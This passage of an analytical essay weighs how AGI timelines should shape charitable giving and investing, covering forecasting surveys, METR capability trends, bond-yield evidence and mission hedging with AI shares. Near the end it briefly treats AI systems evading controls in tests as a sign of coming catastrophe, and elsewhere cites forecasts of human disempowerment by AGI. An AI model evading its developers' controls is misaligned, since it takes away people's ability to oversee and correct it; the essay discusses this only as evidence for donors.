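*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (Cook, 2022) is an early argument for faster giving. It compares fast programmes, such as pain relief, with slow ones, such as education. In one example, the best fast programme does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. If the slow programme's benefits were spread evenly over 20 years, the fast one would be better when the yearly chance of AGI was above about 20%. Cook also suggests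 that funders prepare to spend quickly on fast programmes in case they get a year's warning of AGI.

In the forum discussion *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist, reasoned that if superintelligence went badly, no donor would be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went well, hardly anyone would need help, so donors should give aggressively to global health now. Caleb Maresca pointed out that this leaves out a world where AI replaces most workers, in which billions of people might need help and savings would have grown. Cook replied that human disempowerment or extinction was the most likely result of AGI, so money saved for afterwards would probably be useless.

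Maresca describes the jobless boom, the scenario in which a saved dollar did the most good. Someone who thinks this scenario is unlikely has good reason to agree with ScienceMon. But ScienceMon's argument shows only that money for global health should be given sooner, and doesn't settle whether the donor should fund something else instead.

Jackson Wagner raised that objection in response to Cook's 2022 post. He wrote that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to become convinced that AGI is close and then spend everything on fast-acting help, instead of preparing for the change or trying to influence it. He later explained that he had very large donors in mind and that he considered giving to effective health charities admirable. He also accepted that helping people now looks good to someone who is 99% sure that AI will cause extinction. For less pessimistic donors, he suggested projects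 that would be useful with or without transformative AI, such as reforming clinical trials, getting new treatments to poor countries quickly and reducing the risk of war.

A donor who trusts estimates of what mitigation can achieve will find Wagner's objection hard to answer. With the payoffs in the four-scenario illustration, risk reduction does more good than cash if the donor's credence in an avertable catastrophe is above about 7%. If the payoff of risk reduction were 5 instead of 15, that credence would have to be above 20%. A donor who cannot judge the payoff has a reason to keep funding programmes with measured results, or to divide the money between them and risk reduction.

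*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, by Rethink Priorities, argues that AI does not make other work pointless. Even if AI solves a problem in five years, the progress made before then is worth having, and if there is a 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, health work keeps most of its value. Critics in the comments reply that work on AI could be far more important even if health work loses none of its value. Rethink Priorities doubts that AI work is always far more important but did not try to compare the two.

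Some grantmakers may do more good by staying in their own field. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Chris Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, advises them to support projects that rapid scientific progress would make more valuable. A commenter found it strange to expect AGI soon without considering a move to AI work. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider it and admitted that staying might be a form of denial, but he thought most knew their existing fields better and that AI funders could hire people with years of relevant experience.

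### What funders have changed

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It also raised the most it will pay for a year of healthy life through global health grants from $50 to about $100. Its main reason was the one Berger gave for spending faster, that donors will probably have much more to give later. AI progress was a secondary reason, because Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI could make the world much richer if people manage it safely, which would reduce the later need for aid. It says that a higher probability of transformative AI and shorter timelines are therefore both reasons to spend a fixed global health budget faster.

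The expected donations may never arrive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says they are as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. It calls the increase a one-off surge, so charities that expand because of it could later run short of money.

*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) recommends that people who give thousands of dollars a year carry on as before, because GiveWell's programmes are still among the best available to them. It recommends that those who give millions build up organisations that can use the next wave of money. The author discloses running a fund that might benefit from this advice.

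Donors who pay out faster still have to choose which programmes to fund. GiveWell plans to support some uses of AI in health care, but that does not change how it values a recipient's income in 2050. Coefficient Giving began seeking answers in 2026 with *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth $10 million to $30 million. The call would fund practical preparation, such as capacity for clinical trials in poor countries and tax systems that would still work if wages fell. Coefficient Giving also invites research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change, including whether health should count for more relative to income.

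Changing the weight given to income gains relative to health could redirect a lot of money. Coefficient Giving values a year of healthy life at about $100,000, and Oehlsen reports a value of $35,000 for doubling one person's income for a year. A healthy year therefore counts as much as doubling nearly three people's incomes for a year. If a funder decided that AI had halved the expected value of later income gains, a healthy year would count as much as doubling nearly six people's incomes.

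## How likely each scenario is

People disagree about what donors and governments should do first because they disagree about how likely each scenario is. Someone who is nearly sure of ordinary progress has little reason to save for a jobless boom or prepare large transfers. In the four-scenario illustration, raising the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 12% was enough to change the best use of money.

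Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed survey on the question in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

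Respondents chose between three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it now:

- **Slow:** AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory.

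On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Most respondents therefore expected much better AI by 2030, yet the median growth forecast was about 2.5% a year in every group. That is above the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts, but close to the recent average.

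The table gives the economists' median forecasts, first overall and then on the assumption that progress is rapid.

| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
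| Labour's share of output | 55% | 54% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $81,000 | $84,000 | $87,000 | $93,000 | $100,000 |

Other groups expected more growth from rapid progress. For 2050, the median was 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts (the company and policy groups combined). Karger and colleagues' figure of "around 4%" refers to all the experts, not just the economists.

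In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy booms and the gains are unequal, but work does not disappear. The economy of 2050 is about 25% larger than in their overall forecast. Labour receives 45% of income rather than 50%, but its total income is still about 13% higher, so workers as a group gain. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation to AI, or about 10 million jobs, and most of the rest to an ageing population.

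The economists mostly cited delays. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. Some also expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset part of the gain.

Their forecasts vary widely around the medians. In the rapid scenario, economists as a group put about a 14% chance on participation below 45% in 2050. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of the scenario itself gives about 2%, compared with the illustration's 15% credence in a jobless boom. If a donor lowered that credence to 2% and moved the other 13 points to ordinary progress, the expected value of investing would fall from 1.66 to 1.04, and risk reduction, still at 1.50, would become the best option.

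### What the groups would do about it

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for displaced workers, 62.3% supported more generous unemployment insurance, and 55.8% supported a government programme to speed up AI, costing 0.4% of GDP a year. Only 37.4% supported a basic income of $1,000 a month, and 13.7% supported a guaranteed job for anyone who wanted one. More of the public supported the guaranteed job (57.1%) and the basic income (47.9%). More economists opposed than supported the sixth policy, a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, puts opposition among economists at 45.9%.

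Predicted effects only partly explain which policies the economists favoured. In the rapid scenario, they expected retraining to raise labour force participation by one percentage point by 2030 and add 0.2 points to growth. They expected the AI programme to add 0.3 points to growth, and a basic income to lower participation by two points. But they liked the job guarantee least, even though they expected it to raise participation more than any other policy.

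Respondents stated their support without assuming a particular scenario. An economist who favours retraining in the economy they expect might want a basic income in a jobless boom. Several respondents also wrote that rapid automation could overwhelm programmes designed for a normal labour market. Their answers are therefore weak evidence against preparing larger payments that would start only if jobs disappeared.

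### Why better AI would not settle the argument

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects really disagree about how good AI will get: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested this idea by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread.

The total variance is the average variance within capability scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' average outcomes. For GDP growth in 2030, only 5.1% of the total variance is between scenarios. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Economists expect about one percentage point more growth if progress is rapid, and they give rapid progress a 14% chance, so the variance between scenarios is about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12. The standard deviation of all the forecasts is about 1.5 points, so the total variance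 is about 2.2, and 0.12 is roughly 5% of that.

Most of the remaining 95% is individual economists' own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, which accounts for about 79% of the total. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

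News about AI's abilities could even make growth harder to predict. An economist who learned that AI progress had not been rapid could narrow the standard deviation of their growth forecast from 1.5 points to 1.4, but one who learned that it had been rapid would have to widen it to 2.0. Another panel, which took part in February 2026, provides some evidence that beliefs about AI progress are separate from beliefs about the economy. Its members thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents did, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

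The 5% is probably somewhat too low. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only overall and for the rapid scenario, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Using the medians for all three scenarios, the share between them would be about 8%. Economists may also have pictured different AI systems when they read the same description, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may have been about AI. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the result for economists.

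These economists may be wrong. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and the sample included just two of the very well-known economists Karger and colleagues had hoped to recruit. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards historical values.

### Progress since the survey

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours for the best public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

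The growth rate of METR's time horizon is better established than its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those estimates could move the horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

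Even 12 hours is longer than the one-day programming jobs in the survey's slow scenario, and that scenario's deadline is still four years away. This is a good reason to give the slow scenario a lower probability than the economists' 38.6%, but a weaker reason to expect the rapid scenario, which also requires robots and good judgment. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error.

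Models' judgment has improved less. In one of METR's tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose what to work on, that could limit output, as in the ordinary progress scenario.

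Progress within AI companies is more direct evidence about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Davidson (2026) still infers in *Updates from METR report* that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

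That second step depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more useful research, and more research produces better AI. The doubling suggests that AI can already supply the labour. However, researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage of it could stop extra labour from helping. Davidson thinks the doubling shows that this shortage does not yet prevent all speed-up, but does not rule out that it will later.

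### Timelines

Experts' AI timelines remain much longer than these trends might suggest. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Both groups put the chance of it happening at all at about 80%, so the experts' unconditional chance by 2039 is about 20%. By contrast, Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 63% chance of transformative AI before 2033.

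These forecasts already look too slow for software tasks. The same experts' median forecast for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks was 2030, and superforecasters' was 2028. METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50% success, and the horizon for 80% success is shorter. But even if it were only a tenth as long, it would pass eight hours in about six months at METR's doubling rate.

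The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. For software and mathematics, planners should probably use earlier dates than these panels give. It is less clear from this record whether the panels' dates are too late for the whole milestone, which includes every office profession, or for the economic effects.

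### Explosive growth and extinction

The survey's rapid scenario describes what AI can do by 2030 and doesn't assume explosive growth or human extinction. Respondents could forecast very fast growth, and the AI experts put about a 10% chance on growth of 10% or more under rapid progress. But no group's median was close to the 30% a year that some economists discuss, and respondents couldn't express a risk of extinction through a growth forecast.

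Erdil and Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. If the chance of building such AI were 80%, as the panels thought for office work, the overall chance would be about 40%. Replacing physical labour as well is harder, so their estimate probably implies an overall chance below 40%, though still many times what the economists' forecasts imply.

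The extinction estimates already mentioned include AI researchers' medians of 5% or 10% and LeCun's figure of below 0.01%. The four-scenario table counts only avertable risk, so if money could remove half of the risk, as Jones assumes, the researchers' medians become a credence of 2.5% to 5%. That is below the 7% at which risk reduction overtakes cash in the illustration. To justify giving to risk reduction, a donor who relies on the median researcher would therefore have to assume a payoff higher than 15 or believe that most of the danger is avertable.

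Forecasts of smaller disasters are no substitute for forecasts of extinction, because people could think such a disaster likely and still think extinction almost impossible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

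### The test from interest rates

Unlike survey answers, bond prices depend on what investors do with their money. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to find out whether investors expect transformative AI.

Both good and bad outcomes should push real rates up. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Adding the yearly chance of extinction, h, to the earlier formula for the interest rate gives about

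r = ρ + h + θg

The rate is 3% when savers' impatience (ρ) is 1%, θ is 1, income growth (g) is 2% and there is no extinction risk. It would be 11% if growth were 10%, or 7% if growth stayed at 2% and the extinction risk were 4% a year.

Interest rates can rise even if investors are unsure whether AI will be transformative. At a rate of 3%, a promise of $100 in ten years sells for about $74. Suppose investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that by then they will be dead, or so rich that $100 hardly matters. The promise is now worth about $60, which implies a rate of 5.3%.

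Because real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same interest-rate test to support its sceptical estimate.

Interest rates are no longer low. The US government was paying 2.91% above inflation on ten-year debt on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The ordinary ten-year yield was 5.07%, so expected inflation accounts for only about two percentage points of it. The 30-year yield rose from 4.63% in February to 5.66% in October, then fell to about 5.3% in November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

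We can't infer what investors believe about AI from the observed ten-year real interest rate of 2.9% alone, because nobody knows what the rate would be without AI. If it would be 2%, the observed rate implies about a 9% chance that money stops mattering within ten years. If it would be 1%, the implied chance is 17%, and if it would be 2.9% anyway, the implied chance is zero.

There are many other reasons for high rates. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists inflation, doubts about the Federal Reserve and, above all, US government debt, and notes that rates have also risen in most other large rich countries. Lustig's *America's Risky Debt* (2026) argues that investors now pay less for the supposed safety of US bonds. A rush to own capital before AI arrives could also raise rates.

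Borrowing by AI companies may also be raising Treasury yields. American companies with good credit issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, and the analyst Ed Yardeni argues that this draws money away from government debt (Fortune, 2026). But MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that the effect should be weakening, because investors increasingly treat AI companies' bonds as riskier than the government's.

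The spending behind those bonds may be more informative than the rates. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and planned roughly double that for 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their investment, so the spending implies that they expect very fast growth. This is evidence of what the people running a few companies believe, or are prepared to bet, and other investors may not agree with them.

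### How bond prices react to new models

Studying sudden changes in interest rates avoids the need to know what rates would be without AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around the dates of 30 major AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. If good news about AI made investors expect either riches or extinction, yields should have risen.

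Yields fell around the releases by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then separated the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and yields did not rise around the 13 where it moved later.

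In the standard formula, the average release would mean that investors cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points (at θ = 2), or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" based on an earlier version of the study. The July 2026 version concludes nearly the opposite, that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of assets unrelated to AI.

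Several explanations fit falling yields and optimism about AI at the same time:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while leaving the people who buy bonds poorer, so that bond buyers want to save more.
- The rich save more of their income than others do, so AI fortunes may add to the demand for safe assets.
- Uncertainty about AI may make people save as a precaution, although Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of this.
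- Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, defend the last of these explanations. They calculate that if investors fully allowed for an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year, the value of US debt would rise by $1.3 trillion and yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against their explanation.

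The falls in yields may be smaller or briefer than they appear. If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, the ten-year real rate would now be almost 6% without those releases. The statistical evidence is stronger for the 15 trading days on either side of a release than for the 30 days on either side. After correcting for the number of tests, results as large as those in the longer window would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

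Inferring investors' beliefs from market prices also faces deeper objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new kinds of goods, an extra dollar might stay valuable to people who are already rich, so they would keep saving. People who fear extinction may save anyway, because their plans matter only if they survive. Investors also could not collect on a correct bet on extinction.

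For a donor, the most serious limitation of interest rates as evidence is that a high rate could mean a boom or a catastrophe, which call for opposite uses of money. If rates are low because investors doubt transformative AI, and they are right, there is little reason to save for it. If they are wrong, AI shares may be cheap and saving may pay extremely well. The returns of 10 to 100 times that MacAskill and Davidson discuss require investors to be wrong.

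### What would change the odds

Economists disagree mainly about AI's effects, so it is most useful to observe how people use AI. The economists' forecasts for 2030 can help donors and governments choose which measures to watch.

| | Recent level | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3% | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
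| Growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Labour's share of output | 55% | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Unemployment | – | 5% | 5% | 6% |

AI use at work and electricity use both differ about threefold between the slow and rapid progress scenarios, while unemployment barely differs. A government that relies on unemployment to detect a transformation may therefore notice it late. Heavy AI use without a rise in productivity would support the economists who expect long delays before productivity gains. If productivity also rose quickly, a boom would become more likely, and labour's share of income would help to show which kind of boom it was.

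Suppose labour's share of income fell sharply while output grew fast, and that this combination was four times as likely in a jobless boom as in any other scenario. The illustration's 15% credence in a jobless boom would rise to 0.15 × 4 / (0.15 × 4 + 0.85), or 41%. If the other credences fell in proportion, investing would be worth 3.0 units per dollar and risk reduction 1.0.

An intelligence explosion would look more likely if AI progress kept accelerating while computing power did not grow, and less likely if progress slowed whenever experiments had to wait for chips. In bond markets, a rise in real interest rates in many countries at once after good AI news would be better evidence than a high US rate, because American debt could not easily explain it.

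None of the economic measures would show that an avertable catastrophe was coming. Donors and governments should update their credence in that scenario based on how AI systems behave in tests and in use, for instance whether they evade controls and whether developers can then fix the problem. If a failure of control were twice as likely in a world heading for such a catastrophe as in the others, seeing one would raise a credence from 10% to 18%. Risk reduction would then be worth 2.7 units per dollar and investing 1.5, even if growth had not changed.

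## What saved money will earn and what it will buy

Two donors who agree on the probability of every scenario may still disagree about saving. One may expect higher returns than the other, or expect a dollar to be more useful in the scenarios where investments do well. A donor can't work out how much good saving will do from the average return alone.

Let R be the amount a saved dollar grows to, and M the marginal value of money when the donor spends it. The expected good from saving a dollar is the average of R × M across the scenarios, which equals

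average of R × average of M + covariance of R and M

The covariance is positive if investments pay most when money is most useful, and negative if they pay most when it is least useful.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An AI fund would turn $1 into $2.00 if progress is fast and $0.80 if it is slow, while a steady fund would turn it into $1.50 either way. The table shows the expected good from each fund.

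| Value of a dollar when spent | AI fund | Steady fund |
|---|---|---|
| 3 under fast AI, 1 under slow AI | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 1 under fast AI, 3 under slow AI | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The AI fund's average return is 1.4 and the average value of money is 2, so their product is 2.8 in both rows. The covariance adds 0.6 in the top row and subtracts 0.6 in the bottom one. The AI fund has a lower average return, but it is the better choice if a dollar does more than 1.4 times as much good under fast AI as under slow AI.

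A large donor also has to consider diminishing returns, since a fund that doubles has more to spend on the same projects. At θ = 1, a large donor with the values in the top row should put 86% of its money in the AI fund and the rest in the steady one.

### Mission hedging

Holding assets that pay most when charitable money is needed most is called mission hedging. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, gave the strategy its name and its first formal model. A foundation in the model wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking. It chooses its investments, then an unexpected event changes both the amount of smoking and the price of tobacco shares, and finally it spends all its money on reducing smoking. Moving a dollar from asset k to asset j changes the foundation's expected utility by

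Cov(U, rⱼ − rₖ) + E[U] × E[rⱼ − rₖ]

where U is the marginal value of money and r is an asset's return. This is the earlier formula applied to the difference between two assets. A foundation that fights lung cancer might therefore hold more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would, even if they earn less on average.

The strategy works only if extra money does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. Damage can accelerate, as when a species loses the last part of its habitat. A remedy can also work in proportion to the problem. For example, a campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that this is "a specific strategy for specific foundations," and a foundation with broad aims has no single problem to hedge against.

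In *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, Hillebrandt (2018) extended the idea to AI, suggesting that donors worried about AI invest in the companies building it. The essay gives the example of a climate charity that has $1 million. Oil shares earn it $10,000 if the world warms by 1°C and $60,000 if it warms by 4°C, while a diversified portfolio earns $50,000 either way. Each $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild case and 100 in the severe one. If the two cases are equally likely, then on average oil shares earn $15,000 less but buy 3,050 healthy years instead of 2,750.

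The example would fail if severe warming left nothing useful to pay for. Hillebrandt acknowledges that money might become more valuable as a problem gets worse, then less valuable once it is too late to act. This could easily happen with AI, because moderately fast progress might make safety research more urgent but very fast progress might leave no time to do any. Hillebrandt therefore expects the strategy to work best if AI advances gradually.

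AI shares also may not rise when money would be most useful. Commenters on Hillebrandt's essay point out that an AI scandal could make the danger clearer while lowering share prices, and that other funders might respond to a worsening problem, leaving less for the hedger to do. *When to diversify*, an essay on the same subject, says that considering when money will be useful can favor either diversification or concentrated bets.

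Diversifying now seems better for many donors. Much of the money promised to AI safety and global health is in shares of OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares crash, many funders will cut their grants at once, and a dollar held elsewhere will do unusually large amounts of good, whereas the same causes will have plenty of money if the shares soar. Donors to these causes are therefore in the bottom row of the first table, where the AI fund loses. So is a donor who thinks humanity has a good chance only if AI progress slows, since their money would be most useful after a crash that slowed AI development. But a donor who wants to help displaced workers is probably in the top row, because a jobless boom would enrich AI companies just when those workers needed help.

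### Testing the hedge

In 2022, Dickens tested mission hedging for AI by comparing AI shares with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. He assumed that the value of money rises in proportion to AI progress. Under that assumption, the result depends on how unpredictable AI progress is and how closely the shares follow it.

Dickens had no direct measure of AI progress, so he estimated its volatility, the typical yearly deviation from trend, in three ways. He got 18% to 20% from industry revenues, about 15% from scores on AI benchmarks, and 4% to 9% from changes in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between an industry's share returns and its revenue averaged about 0.2, as did the correlation between chip company shares and AI benchmark scores. Dickens concluded that the correlation with AI progress would be at most 0.3 for a simple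 portfolio of AI shares, and probably no more than 0.5 even for a carefully designed one.

The covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two volatilities. With a correlation of 0.3, 15% volatility for AI progress and 25% for AI shares, it is worth about 1.1 percentage points of return a year. Dickens expected AI shares to return 7% a year, and a global portfolio bought partly with borrowed money to return 12%. His full model also counts how much risk each asset adds to what donors already own, which helps the AI shares. The table gives the correlation AI shares would need to beat the global portfolio.

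| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

Dickens expected better returns from a portfolio of shares chosen for low prices and recent gains, and the hedge did worse than that portfolio even on optimistic assumptions. It also did worse in a second model, where faster progress matters because it leaves savings less time to grow. Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move more money into the hedge. Donors who cannot borrow to invest were an exception, because much of the share portfolio's advantage came from borrowing.

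Several of these inputs have changed since 2022, when AI was a small part of most large technology firms' business. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five biggest builders of AI infrastructure planned to invest the equivalent of 2.4% of American GDP in 2026, up from 0.6% in 2022, so their shares should now follow AI progress more closely. Borrowing probably also costs more than the 2% Dickens assumed. If it cost 5% and the investments earned no more than before, the 12% return would fall to about 5%, although higher interest rates have probably raised expected returns too.

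Dickens also assumed that donors had almost no money in the hedge, which is no longer true of donors as a group. They are now more likely to have too much in one or two AI companies than too little, so another dollar of AI shares is worth less to them than it was in 2022.

Owning AI shares may also influence what a donor is willing to fund. A foundation with shares in an AI company would lose money if governments restricted AI development, which could make it reluctant to support restrictions even when they are its best option.

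### Whether tenfold returns are plausible

Some people would buy AI shares because they expect them to beat the market, rather than as a hedge. In the Forethought conversation, MacAskill and Davidson say returns of 10 to 100 times are plausible. Over five years, a tenfold return requires growth of 58% a year, and a hundredfold return requires 151%.

Anthropic has already grown that fast. It raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in 2026, nearly 16 times as much, although earlier shareholders gained less than that because the company issued new shares. Another such rise would be much harder. If OpenAI and Anthropic, together worth roughly $1.8 trillion, became a hundred times as valuable, they would be worth $180 trillion, more than a third of all the wealth in the world today. A hundredfold return therefore requires a far larger economy, or one in which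 a few companies hold most of the wealth.

The efficient market hypothesis says that prices already reflect what investors know, so nobody can expect to beat the market without taking more risk. A reader of Manifund's essay objects that if outsized returns were so easy to get, everyone able to earn them should be competing with Jane Street, a highly profitable trading firm. In 2023, Chow and two colleagues left open the possibility that markets were badly underestimating AI. One of those colleagues, Basil Halperin, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

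But a very high return in a boom doesn't require a mistake by investors. Suppose an AI share will pay $10 if AI transforms the economy and $0.50 if it does not, and investors think the chance of transformation is 10%. The average payout is $1.45. Leaving out interest, the price depends on how much investors will want the money in a boom:

| Value of a dollar to investors in the boom | Price of the share | Average return | Return in the boom |
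|---|---|---|---|
| The same as otherwise | $1.45 | None | 6.9-fold |
| A tenth as much, because they are rich | $0.55 | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| Twice as much, because they are poorer | $2.45 | A loss of 41% | 4.1-fold |

In the middle row, a donor can earn an excellent average return without knowing more than the market, but benefits only if money can still do good after most investors have stopped needing it. In the last row, investors buy AI shares as insurance, as households do in Chen's model, and the shares earn less on average than other assets. A donor who is more confident of a boom than the market can expect to do better in any of the three cases. If the donor puts the chance of a boom at 30%, the average payout is $3.35, or 2.3 times the price in the first row.

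Wachter and Wachter give a more cautious estimate of average returns, even though their model allows for a large AI boom. They infer from the firms' investment plans that productivity in the AI sector will rise 2.7-fold, then add a 50% chance of another such jump in each of two years. GDP grows by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, depending on how many jumps occur. Yet the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, and the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares in general rises by about three points. Together these would add about 19% to a portfolio over five years. AI shares could earn more than the average share, but on these figures a tenfold average return would require either a very different kind of risk or a large mistake by investors.

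AI shares have also fallen sharply at times. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022. Option prices have implied a yearly volatility of 60% for Nvidia, at which a share has about a 15% chance of halving within a year. Few companies do as well as Nvidia. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American shares traded since 1926 and found that most earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government debt. Only 4% of companies produced the whole market's net gain.

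In July 2026, shares in chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value. The shares may not have been overpriced, and they could still rise tenfold. But AI shares can fall for reasons unrelated to AI progress, such as a recession or higher interest rates. If that happened while AI was still advancing quickly, a mission hedger would have less money just when that money was meant to do the most good.

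Donors can gain from an AI boom without putting all their money into AI companies by holding a broad share index. If AI companies make up a fifth of the index and rise tenfold while everything else stays flat, the index rises 2.8-fold. The donor gives up most of the gain from holding only AI shares, but doesn't have to guess which companies will succeed and loses much less if AI shares collapse.

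### A race to own AI

Wealth could be worth accumulating for another reason, because it may determine who controls the AI systems that replace human workers. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy where transformative AI replaces all human labour on arrival. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share of AI labour is proportional to

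(household wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. The higher λ is, the larger the share that goes to richer households.

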